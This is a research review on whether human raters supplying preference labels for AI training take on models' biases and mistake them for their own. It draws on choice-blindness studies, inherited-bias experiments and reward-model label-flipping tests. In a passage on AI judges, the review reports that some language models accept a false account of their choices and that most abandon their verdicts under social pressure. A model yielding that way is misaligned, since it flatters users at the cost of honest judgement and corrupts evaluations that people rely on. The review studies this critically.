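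"With AI support" is also a coarse answer. A participant could think of an idea, type it to the chatbot and paste back the chatbot's version. The record would count that idea as AI-supported, though the participant could fairly say it came to them "on my own". Some of the errors may be like this. The design also leaves out degrees of help, such as an AI suggestion that leads someone to a different idea.

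The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025 that is now far behind the best ones. Stronger models might give more unusual ideas, whose source would be easier to remember, or write text that people find harder to distinguish from their own. We can't tell which from this experiment. It also tested participants' memory after only one delay, of about a week, and they could not look at their chat histories.

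As in the older experiments, participants did not judge anything, so it is still unknown whether a rater who chooses between two answers would later mistake a reason from an AI's critique for their own.

Zindulka concludes in the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026) that asking people afterwards how they made something does not give realistic results, and recommends documenting the process from the start. Raters who are asked on a form "Did you use AI for this answer?" could therefore give sincere but wrong replies.

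### Many readers miss the label altogether

People can only remember a source if they noticed it. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, analysed data from 774 adults in Germany who had each read a short text about nutrition. ChatGPT had written all the texts, but only half of the readers saw a sentence underneath that named it as the author. The readers rated the text and drafted a message telling a friend about it. The researchers then asked them whether the text had mentioned who wrote it.

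Of the 383 people who had seen the label, 58.5% said no source had been given. Only 135 (35%) correctly named ChatGPT or an AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to answer correctly.

The researchers asked within the same survey, so these people had only minutes to forget. Many probably never noticed the label, but the experiment can't show how many noticed it and then forgot. They also had little reason to care who wrote the text, which got similar ratings with and without the label.

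Readers almost never mentioned the source in what they passed on. Of the 569 people who wrote a usable message, 17 (3%) mentioned AI. This figure slightly overstates the omission because it includes people who never saw the label. If half of the message writers saw the label, at most about 6% of that half mentioned AI.

In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) studied memory for authorship more directly by testing whether 101 people spontaneously sorted content into AI-written and human-written. They used a processing tree to separate this sorting from other influences on the answers. People had poor recall of which category the content belonged to. The study was an initial one, and the researchers planned a follow-up.

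Unlike both groups, raters usually know that a model wrote the answers they are comparing. They are more like these readers when a batch mixes human and AI answers, or when a small label on the screen marks a critique or suggested score as AI-generated.

### Looking something up and believing one knew it

People can also mistake facts they have looked up for things they already knew. Sanchez (2022), in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, describes eight experiments by Adrian Ward, the last of which tested source memory directly. Participants answered 50 general-knowledge questions from memory, with Google, or with Wikipedia. They then saw those questions again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said where each answer had come from. Google users credited online information to themselves more often than Wikipedia users did, even though both tools provided the same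 answers, according to the McCombs School of Business' *We’re Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*.

Ward argues that reading through a Wikipedia page reminds people that they are using an outside source, while a quick answer from Google can feel like something they already knew. His other experiments support this. People who had used Google expected to score higher on a later test without it than people who had not used it, but they scored no higher. They were less confident in their own abilities if they had to write down an answer before searching. When results took 25 seconds to appear, which gave them time to find out whether they knew the answer, they were no more confident than people who had not searched.

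Chatbots also give direct answers with little surrounding material, so people seem likely to make the same mistake with them, though Ward's experiments tested only search.

Other studies of online search measure confidence rather than source memory. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found in nine experiments that people who had searched for explanations online rated their own knowledge more highly, even on unrelated questions. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, point out that those experiments did not measure what people knew, so they could not show that the ratings were too high. Pieschl (2021) scored people's written explanations and did find more overconfidence among those who had used the internet.

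Mattes and Pieschl repeated that test with 166 people. On a seven-point confidence scale, people overrated their answers by 0.55 points after using the internet and 0.25 points without it. The difference is small and statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the internet can only increase overconfidence. Overconfidence also fell when people saw the criteria by which others would score their explanations. Some of the overconfidence may therefore arise because people have a lower standard for a good explanation, rather than because they are confused about whose knowledge they were using.

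Searching for information, rather than just reading it, seems to make people overestimate what they know. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching. Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, in *Information without knowledge*, found in five experiments that people who searched for material learned less of it than people who received it directly, but were at least as confident that they had mastered it. Raters who only read the answers in front of them resemble the people who received the material, so the risk of overestimating their own knowledge is probably greater for raters who look up claims while checking an answer.

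### Does AI help make people overrate themselves?

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school entrance test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. The participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI in earlier research, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. A second study of 452 people found the same pattern, this time with its own comparison group without AI and payment for accurate self-assessment.

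These participants estimated a score they had achieved with ChatGPT's help. Someone who trusts ChatGPT too much would overestimate that score even if they remembered exactly which answers it had supplied, so the result is better evidence of misplaced trust than of source misattribution.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) compared a standard chatbot with three designs meant to make students think harder. Students who used the standard chatbot learned the least but still felt they understood the material well.

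*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) offers evidence against a general tendency for AI assistance to make people think they know more than they do. Its 704 participants each worked in one of five conditions and then predicted their scores on a final test. On average, participants in every condition underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 with ordinary AI assistance. The differences across the five groups were small enough to be due to chance. Even when AI assistance does make people overestimate their knowledge, they may still remember where a particular answer came from.

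## Do people keep an AI's errors after the AI is gone?

People who have worked with an AI that makes one consistent mistake often keep making it when they work alone. In one experiment, medical students who had used such an AI repeated its error in 26% of the relevant cases after its advice stopped, compared with 1% for students who had never had its help. The students were sorting images, however, rather than rating model outputs. It is also unclear whether they mistook the AI's view for their own, because nobody asked them where their later judgements came from.

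### An AI that is wrong about one kind of case

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a disease and an AI to diagnose it. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had the disease. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and the other half had the reverse rule. Everyone practised the rule, and then some saw the AI's diagnosis above each image while others worked alone.

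The AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples. It classified the other ten, which had 40% dark cells, as though most of their cells were dark. None of these ten appeared among the first ten samples, so participants had some reason to trust the AI before it made a mistake. The mistake was not hard to spot, since people working alone misclassified only about 6% of these samples.

In the first experiment, the AI group had the AI's help throughout. The 85 psychology students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.69 for the 84 without it. The next two experiments used an online panel and added a second stage. The table shows how often each group misclassified the samples with 40% dark cells.

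| Experiment and group | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second: AI, then alone (100 people) | 35% | 18% |
| Second: alone throughout (99 people) | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI, then alone (98 people) | 37% | 33% |
| Third: alone, then AI (99 people) | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, removing the AI halved the error rate but left it more than three times as high as in the group that had always worked alone. In the third, the error rate barely fell, even though participants were told in the instructions that the AI was off. Working alone first did not protect people either, as their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI started advising them.

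The unaided stages also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five as though most cells were dark, compared with 2.15 for people who had not. In the third, the figures were 3.72 and 2.65. The AI had never advised anyone on such samples, so participants must have learned something more general from its labels.

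People varied widely around these averages. In the third experiment, the unaided error rate had a mean of 33% and a standard deviation of 38 points, so some people must have made the AI's error on most of the critical samples while others seldom made it. When a few raters supply much of the data, as in WebGPT, the damage would depend heavily on which of them had picked up the error.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who had let the AI do the work may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from its labels. If they had only needed time, they should have made fewer errors as the unaided stage went on, but in the third experiment their errors did not reliably decrease. The results for the evenly mixed samples also support the second explanation.

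### Medical students did the same

*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with 86 medical students, 43 of whom used the AI. Medical students might have taken a diagnosis more seriously than an online panel did, although the task required no medical knowledge. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

The students misclassified 35% of the critical samples with the AI's advice on the screen, and 26% when they then worked alone. The control group's error rate was 1% in both stages. On the evenly mixed samples, the students who had used the AI chose the answer matching its error 76% of the time, compared with 39% in the control group.

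That 37-point gap may be more relevant to raters than the 25-point gap on the critical samples, because a rater choosing between two good answers often has no clear rule to apply, much like a student looking at a sample that is half dark and half light. The analogy is limited, though, because counting coloured cells is very different from judging an essay.

Vicente and colleagues also found what they interpret as a small lasting benefit of accurate advice. On samples where the AI's advice had been right, students who had used it made almost no errors when they later worked alone, while the control group made errors 2% of the time.

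### People who judge first still drift

In these experiments, people could see the AI's label while they decided. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had people answer before they saw the AI's answer. On each trial, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

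The AI had learned its bias from people. An earlier group of 50 participants had called 53% of the sets more sad, and the researchers trained an image-recognition network on their 5,000 answers. The network then classified 65% of new sets as more sad. It enlarged the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, and a model can predict inconsistent labels better by favoring the more common answer. The network reproduced a three-point bias without enlarging it when the labels were otherwise accurate, but classified every set as more sad when it was trained on random labels with the same bias. Human preference labels are inconsistent too, so a reward model might enlarge a small bias in the same way, though Glickman and Sharot did not test one.

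Fifty new participants judged 150 sets alone and then 300 with the AI. On each of the 300, they answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the cases where the AI's answer was different and almost never when it was the same.

Participants' first answers also changed over time. When working alone, they had called 49.9% of the sets more sad. This rose to an average of 56.3% over the 300 trials with the AI, and to 61.4% in the last 50. Because participants judged each set before seeing the AI's answer, that answer could not influence their first one, but the AI's answers to earlier sets still did.

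People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's changed their own in only 11.3% of disagreements, and their first answers showed no reliable drift. However, those human partners were also less biased than the AI, so there was less bias to pick up. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more versions in which they misled participants about the partner:

| Partner | What participants believed | Changed answer when partner disagreed | "More sad" in last block |
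|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% |

Whether people immediately gave way to their partner depended mostly on whether they believed the partner was an AI. The slower drift depended on both that belief and the partner's answers. A rater who knows that a model wrote a critique may therefore absorb more of its bias than one who thinks a colleague wrote it.

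The AI was still present in this experiment, giving its verdict after every answer, so participants may have started to give the answers they expected from it. Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments avoids this problem. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. The share of participants' choices that were white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while in a control group that saw abstract patterns it went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

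### Did people know they had been influenced?

Glickman and Sharot studied awareness with a different task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Participants worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one that overestimated by 25 points on average, and a noisy one that made large random errors. They always gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. With the biased algorithm, their estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6 when they worked alone. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

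Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced their responses. They reported more influence from the accurate algorithm than from the biased one, although the two had changed their judgements by the same amount on a standardised scale. They rated the biased and noisy algorithms as about equally influential, although the noisy one had no detectable effect on their bias.

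So people underestimated how much the biased algorithm affected them, at least relative to the accurate one. But on every trial they had decided how much weight to give the algorithm in a joint answer, and they may have been thinking of those decisions when they rated its influence. They may have been reluctant to trust the biased algorithm and reported that correctly, without noticing that their own estimates had moved.

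### Better judgement or a lower threshold?

A person whose accuracy changes after working with an AI may have become better at telling cases apart, or just more inclined to give a particular answer. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can confuse the two when they look only at accuracy. They can separate them with signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception.

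Suppose a rater checks 100 faulty answers and 100 sound ones, and flags those that seem faulty. *H* is the share of faulty answers that the rater flags, and *F* is the share of sound answers flagged by mistake. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(69%) is about 0.5 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Two formulas then describe the rater:

- Discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). A higher value means that the rater is better at telling faulty answers from sound ones.
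- Threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A negative value means that the rater flags answers readily, and a positive value means that the rater is reluctant to flag them.

In this invented example, the rater takes one test before working with an AI, and the other rows show two ways the rater could have changed afterwards.

| Rater | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
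| Before working with the AI | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| Afterwards, with better discrimination | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Afterwards, with a lower threshold | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |

A test that contained only faulty answers would show the same improvement in both cases, from 69% to 84%. But the rater with the lower threshold has learned nothing about faults and now flags half of the sound answers too.

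Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found this ambiguity in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente (2026), in which medical students practised diagnosis with different kinds of AI support and then worked alone. Thirty of the later cases depended on a criterion that the students had to discover for themselves. Students who had received feedback on their own and the AI's decisions got 55.8% of these cases right, compared with 48.0% for students who had received only the AI's advice. Cabitza and Vicente took this difference as evidence of learning.

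However, the right answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so students who had become more willing to answer "positive" would also have scored higher. On the 40 cases with known criteria, the feedback group did worse, getting 74.2% right compared with 78.3%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 66.3% and 65.3%. This pattern suggests a lower threshold for answering "positive", but confirming that would require separate error rates for positive and negative cases.

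The same reasoning changes how to read the tissue experiments. The correct rule puts the threshold at 50% dark cells. An AI that classifies samples with 40% dark cells as mostly dark, but gets those with 30% right, behaves as if its threshold were about 35%. Someone who adopts that threshold will repeat the AI's error and also classify evenly mixed samples as mostly dark. They should make fewer mistakes on samples with 60% dark cells, which are now further from the threshold. The medical students' small improvement could therefore be a side effect of the error they had picked up, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out.

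A lower threshold should also cause more mistakes on samples with 30% dark cells, which are now closer to it. The figures from Vicente and Matute's third experiment fit both predictions, though the differences are small. People working alone after using the AI misclassified 5% of the samples with 30% dark cells, compared with 0% for people who had not yet used it. For samples with 60% dark cells, the figures were 1% and 4%.

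The medical students' improvement is also doubtful because the published tests treat every response as independent, although each student gave many. The control group's 2% error rate is about 13 mistakes in 645 responses, and two or three careless students could have made them all. The inherited error is much harder to attribute to a few students, because a rate of 26% over five samples each means that at least 11 of the 43 students made it.

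### How long does it last, and does it happen outside the laboratory?

The experiments with biased AIs tested people in the same session in which they used the AI, so the results can't show whether the effect would last until a rater's next shift. Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a longer break, and Glickman and Sharot also leave the question open.

The best evidence on duration in this group of studies comes from a study of an AI that corrected errors. Corbett and Tangen (2026) recruited 375 people who held misconceptions about psychology. Some discussed their misconception with an AI that argued against it, and others had a neutral conversation with an AI. In the reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, belief in the misconception on a scale from 0 to 100 was 36.6 points lower in the first group immediately afterwards and 20.8 points lower after two months. An AI can affect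 what people believe for at least two months, although a conversation that gives reasons may have a more lasting effect than a label alone.

About 62% of the reduction in that gap came from the neutral group, whose belief in the misconceptions fell without any correction. A study that followed only the corrected group would have missed this. A study that followed only raters who see an AI's verdicts could have the same problem, because raters' standards may change over a six-week contract whether or not they see those verdicts.

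Working with an AI doesn't always reduce people's understanding of a task. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina solved a business problem with or without a chatbot and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used the chatbot did no worse on the questions, and less-educated participants did slightly better. But the researchers had not given the chatbot a systematic error, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would resist its mistakes.

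Forecasting offers a possible test outside the laboratory. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models across categories of question. The correlation fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT appeared to −0.28 afterwards, when it should have risen if forecasters had been picking up the models' errors. The mix of questions may have changed, so this is weak evidence against carry-over. The high correlation before ChatGPT probably arose because models had learned human biases from their training data, so a resemblance alone doesn't prove contamination.

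### Is any of this source misattribution?

As far as these experiments can show, source misattribution probably explains little of the error that people kept. The tissue samples in the unaided stage were new images, so participants had no earlier AI verdicts on them to mistake for their own. Participants were applying a general rule, and they may have known that it came from the AI.

Someone could also follow the AI's rule deliberately, because an AI that is right about five samples in six might seem to have found something that the instructions left out. Among the medical students who used the AI, those who reported following its advice more closely also made more of its errors when they later worked alone (correlation 0.63). So the students who repeated the most errors tended to know that they had relied on the AI, at least while they were using it.

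A student who came to believe that the original instructions had said to classify such samples as the AI did would be misattributing the rule. None of the questionnaires could detect this, because they covered whether people trusted the AI, followed it and noticed its errors, but not where they got the rule they used afterwards. People judging the faces may have had no belief about the source at all. A slight change in how sad a crowd looks is not an idea anyone remembers having, unlike the solutions Zindulka's participants claimed as their own.

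To find out, researchers would have to ask raters where the standards behind their later judgements came from. They could have raters read AI critiques that each apply an unusual standard, such as marking an answer down for opening with a definition, and randomly assign the standards each rater sees. A week later, the raters would judge new pairs of answers without the AI and give their reasons. The researchers would ask where each rater had first met the standard only after this, because asking earlier might change the judgements. Raters could answer that they met it in the instructions, in their own experience, in an AI critique or somewhere they can't remember.

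The wording of the question would matter, because someone who learned a standard from an AI and now agrees with it could truthfully answer yes to "Is this your own view?" Raters who had never seen the standard would again serve as the baseline. If 30% of the raters who had seen it used it and credited their own experience, compared with 10% of the baseline group, the 20-point difference would be evidence of misattribution. Raters who used the standard and credited the AI would show carry-over without a memory error. The standard should lead to the right choice in some of the new pairs and the wrong choice in others, so that the researchers could also tell whether raters' judgement had improved or their threshold had merely moved.

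## Do raters notice when a preference they did not express is attributed to them?

Raters usually do not object, though some may notice and say nothing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed 50 online workers AI answers they had just rejected, told them they had chosen these answers, and asked them why. The workers objected in only 18 of 200 cases. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that a choice presented as their own is not the one they made.

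The experiments on unconscious plagiarism tested whether people knew whose idea something was, while choice blindness experiments test whether people know their own judgements, which are what many raters supply. However, some people who don't report a switched judgement have noticed the switch, and researchers disagree about how many.

### Swapped faces

In the first experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand them the other face instead.

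Participants objected at once in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. Participants missed swaps between faces that looked quite different about as often as swaps between similar ones.

Independent raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found participants' explanations for the swapped faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for the other faces. Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped face had, so they could not have been explaining their original choice. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding.

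### Reversed opinions and later preferences

People may have little reason to care which stranger's face they picked, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, then had them read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Before the reading, the researchers secretly used a slip of paper to reverse two of the statements. Someone who had wanted to forbid government surveillance of email, for instance, now seemed to want to permit it.

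Participants noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, but 69% of participants missed at least one, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants were better at noticing reversals of strong opinions, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen the most extreme rating on the scale.

A false attribution can also change what people prefer later. In another experiment with faces, 40 people chose from the same pairs twice (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*). They repeated their first choice 93% of the time for ordinary pairs, but only 57% for pairs with a swap. The rate was 44% when they had not noticed the swap.

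Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, gave 37 students a computer version of the task and tested their memory after a break of about 15 minutes. The students recognised faces from swapped and ordinary trials equally well. But when asked whether a face was the one they had originally chosen, they were right 78% of the time for ordinary trials and 62% for swapped ones. When they had let the swap pass, they were right only 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

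The effect on opinions can last at least a week. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people to rate political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. People accepted about half of these changes. A week later, 41% of their ratings on the accepted items were still on the opposite side from their original answer, compared with 10% on the items they had corrected.

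That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people probably accept changes more readily on issues where they have no firm view. Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones is fairer, since Strandberg and colleagues chose at random which answers to alter. By that measure, false feedback moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and by about 5 points after a week. They found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

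Other studies have found mixed results on whether people's preferences shift towards those falsely attributed to them. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered Swedish voters' answers to a policy survey shortly before an election. The voters' intentions moved 15.9 points towards the false answers on a 100-point scale, while a control group's moved 1.7 points. An experiment in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), also found choice blindness, but voting intentions did not change. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that preferences for faces changed immediately after a swap, but according to Strandberg and colleagues the change had disappeared a week later.

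### How many people notice and say nothing?

Most of these studies count a swap as unnoticed unless the participant mentions it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Their 64 participants chose between pictures on a computer and then explained their choices, some of which the researchers had swapped. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs.

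In the experiment with colour photographs, participants picked out 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs. Many who had not objected said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the mismatch was part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened, a sign of surprise, when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they objected.

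The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like many earlier studies, and participants picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they had not reported. However, this figure depends heavily on the pictures, and it may include swaps that people worked out only after learning about the trick. We can't assume the same percentage applies to text.

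### Fifty people rate AI answers

Wu applied the method to a rater's task, although the participants were recruited from the online panel Prolific and were not working raters. Each participant compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. In 10 of the trials, the next page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. In four of those 10, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected. The page did not label the answer "A" or "B", and participants could not see the two answers side by side again.

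Participants did not object in 91% of the swapped trials (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 200 trials as independent although each person contributed four. Eleven people made all 18 objections.

Wu also had AI raters sort the written reasons by which answer they described, and then checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
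|---|---:|---:|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that referred to the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

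Only 21% of the trials gave positive evidence like this that someone had adopted the false choice. People whose reasons fitted their original choice may have noticed the swap or written from memory without rereading the page. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original picture as noticing. By a similar standard, Wu's participants could have noticed as many as 43.5% of the swaps. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

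For source misattribution, it is crucial whether a rater notices the mistake, even if they don't report it, because a rater who notices doesn't believe that the choice was theirs. Wu argues that silent noticing makes no difference to a developer because the platform receives no complaint either way, and that is true of error reporting.

Participants may also have had few firm preferences. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

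The 91% measures how readily people go along with a false account of their choice, not how often preference labels are wrong. Wu swapped the answers after participants had chosen freely, so the swaps did not alter the labels. Real platforms don't swap answers, and professional ones often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a mix-up easier to spot.

### Would AI judges notice?

Developers also use language models as judges, so Wu tested whether 15 models would accept a false account of their choices. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are well behind the current best. Each model judged 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then calmly replied as though the model had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

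Nine models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. This test requires little memory, because the model's first reply stays in the text it processes. Wu therefore repeated it with a first reply that contained only the chosen label, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but only four of the 15 models showed a significant increase, and six still almost never accepted the false choice. Some AI judges evidently relied on their written reasons to keep track of their choice, but most did not.

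Social pressure worked much better than misattribution. Wu described the models' choices correctly but told them the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested properly in this condition, the median model gave way in 91.4% of cases. The models were yielding to a stated opinion without mistaking whose it was.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

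Wu's third experiment measured how much damage wrong labels do once they are in the training data. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs after flipping some of the labels, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one. Training minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

- x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater preferred (the "winner"), and y_l is the one the rater rejected (the "loser").
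- r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to answer y.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 becomes 50%, a gap of 2 becomes 88% and a gap of −2 becomes 12%.
- L is the loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the rater's choice.

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order. A flipped label swaps the preferred answer (y_w) with the rejected one (y_l), so training raises the score of the answer that the rater rejected.

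Random label flips mostly shrink the gap between the scores a model gives to two types of answer. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answers of type A to answers of type B. The gap that minimises the average loss is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 10% of the labels flip at random, A is preferred in 82% of the data and the best gap falls to 1.5. With 30% flipped, A is still preferred in 66% of the data and the best gap is 0.7. The model ranks A above B as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

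The table shows this invented example next to Wu's results for the smaller of two reward models (86 million parameters). Accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the model's choice matches the human label.

| Labels flipped | Gap in the invented example | Accuracy lost in Wu's test | Pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.2 | – | – |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.9 points | 11% |
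| 30% | 0.7 | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels flipped, the model's choice changed on 11% of the pairs, but its accuracy hardly changed because nearly as many choices went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The average score gap was much more sensitive. It halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model, and when 32.6% were wrong for a model with 2 billion parameters. More complex statistical tests could detect even 10% flipped labels, but they require several retrained models or a clean reference, which developers usually lack.

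The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. In two further tests, Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps (clear pairs) or those with the smallest (close pairs). Flips on the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal and changed the smaller model's ranking of 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% for flips on the clear pairs. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what the model learns. The formula alone doesn't account for this, because a wrong label on a clear pair produces the larger loss. If the result holds for bigger models, swayed raters could be especially damaging to feedback data, since people are probably easiest to sway when two answers seem about equally good.

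Finally, Wu tested the reward models on a practical task, best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a clean reward model scored that answer. Selection by a clean model improved the score by 0.335, but selection by a model trained with half of the labels flipped did no better than picking at random. Each corrupted model's own score for its selected answer still rose as the number of answers increased. This rise is bound to happen, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, but it can give a developer a false impression of progress.

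### Random flips and shifts in one direction

Unlike Wu's flips, errors from contamination would be systematic. Raters who have absorbed a model's view would favour the same kinds of answer, so their errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

Suppose one pair in ten contrasts legal advice that sets a deadline with advice that doesn't. Unexposed raters prefer the deadline in 40% of these pairs, and raters who have read many AI answers prefer it in 60%. Exposure has changed a net 2% of all labels, far below the levels at which Wu's score gaps halved. Yet the reward model learns to score advice with deadlines higher, when it would otherwise have learned to score it lower. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only make this result more certain. Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either if raters with the same exposure had labelled the test pairs.

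Real labels contain errors that lean one way. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters were systematically inconsistent in two feedback datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Random flipping is therefore a poor model of how human labels go wrong, though these results don't show that AI exposure caused the inconsistency.

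### Written reasons and repeated answers

A developer who doubts a label might ask the rater to explain it, but Wu's results suggest that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the rater reached the judgement independently. The reasons people gave for swapped answers were about as long as their other reasons and took about as long to write. However, of the 111 that were specific and contained no objection, 62% fitted the answer the person had actually chosen. A reviewer could therefore have spotted many of the mismatches by comparing the reasons with both answers, but not by checking only whether they sounded sensible.

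Asking for reasons might strengthen a false belief. In Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment, people who accepted an altered answer changed their opinion more if they had to justify that answer. But across all altered answers, including the ones people corrected, having to give reasons made no reliable difference.

A rater who gives the same answer twice may not be expressing an independent view. In the experiments with faces and political opinions, many people who accepted a false answer gave it again when asked later. If a rater has come to see a model's preference as their own, a second judgement may only show that the preference has lasted.

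## Which steps of collecting feedback data are exposed, and how far do labels shift?

Raters are most open to source misattribution when they write something, or repeat a judgement, after reading model output. Choosing between two answers on the screen hardly depends on source memory. But labels can also shift substantially without any memory error. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that a majority of raters applied 40% of a model's labels when they had not seen its suggestions, and more than 80% when they had.

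### Choices and scores

A rater comparing two answers can see both, so memory matters only for the standards and background knowledge the rater brings. Scoring a single answer probably relies more on memory, because the rater has to compare it with a remembered idea of a good answer.

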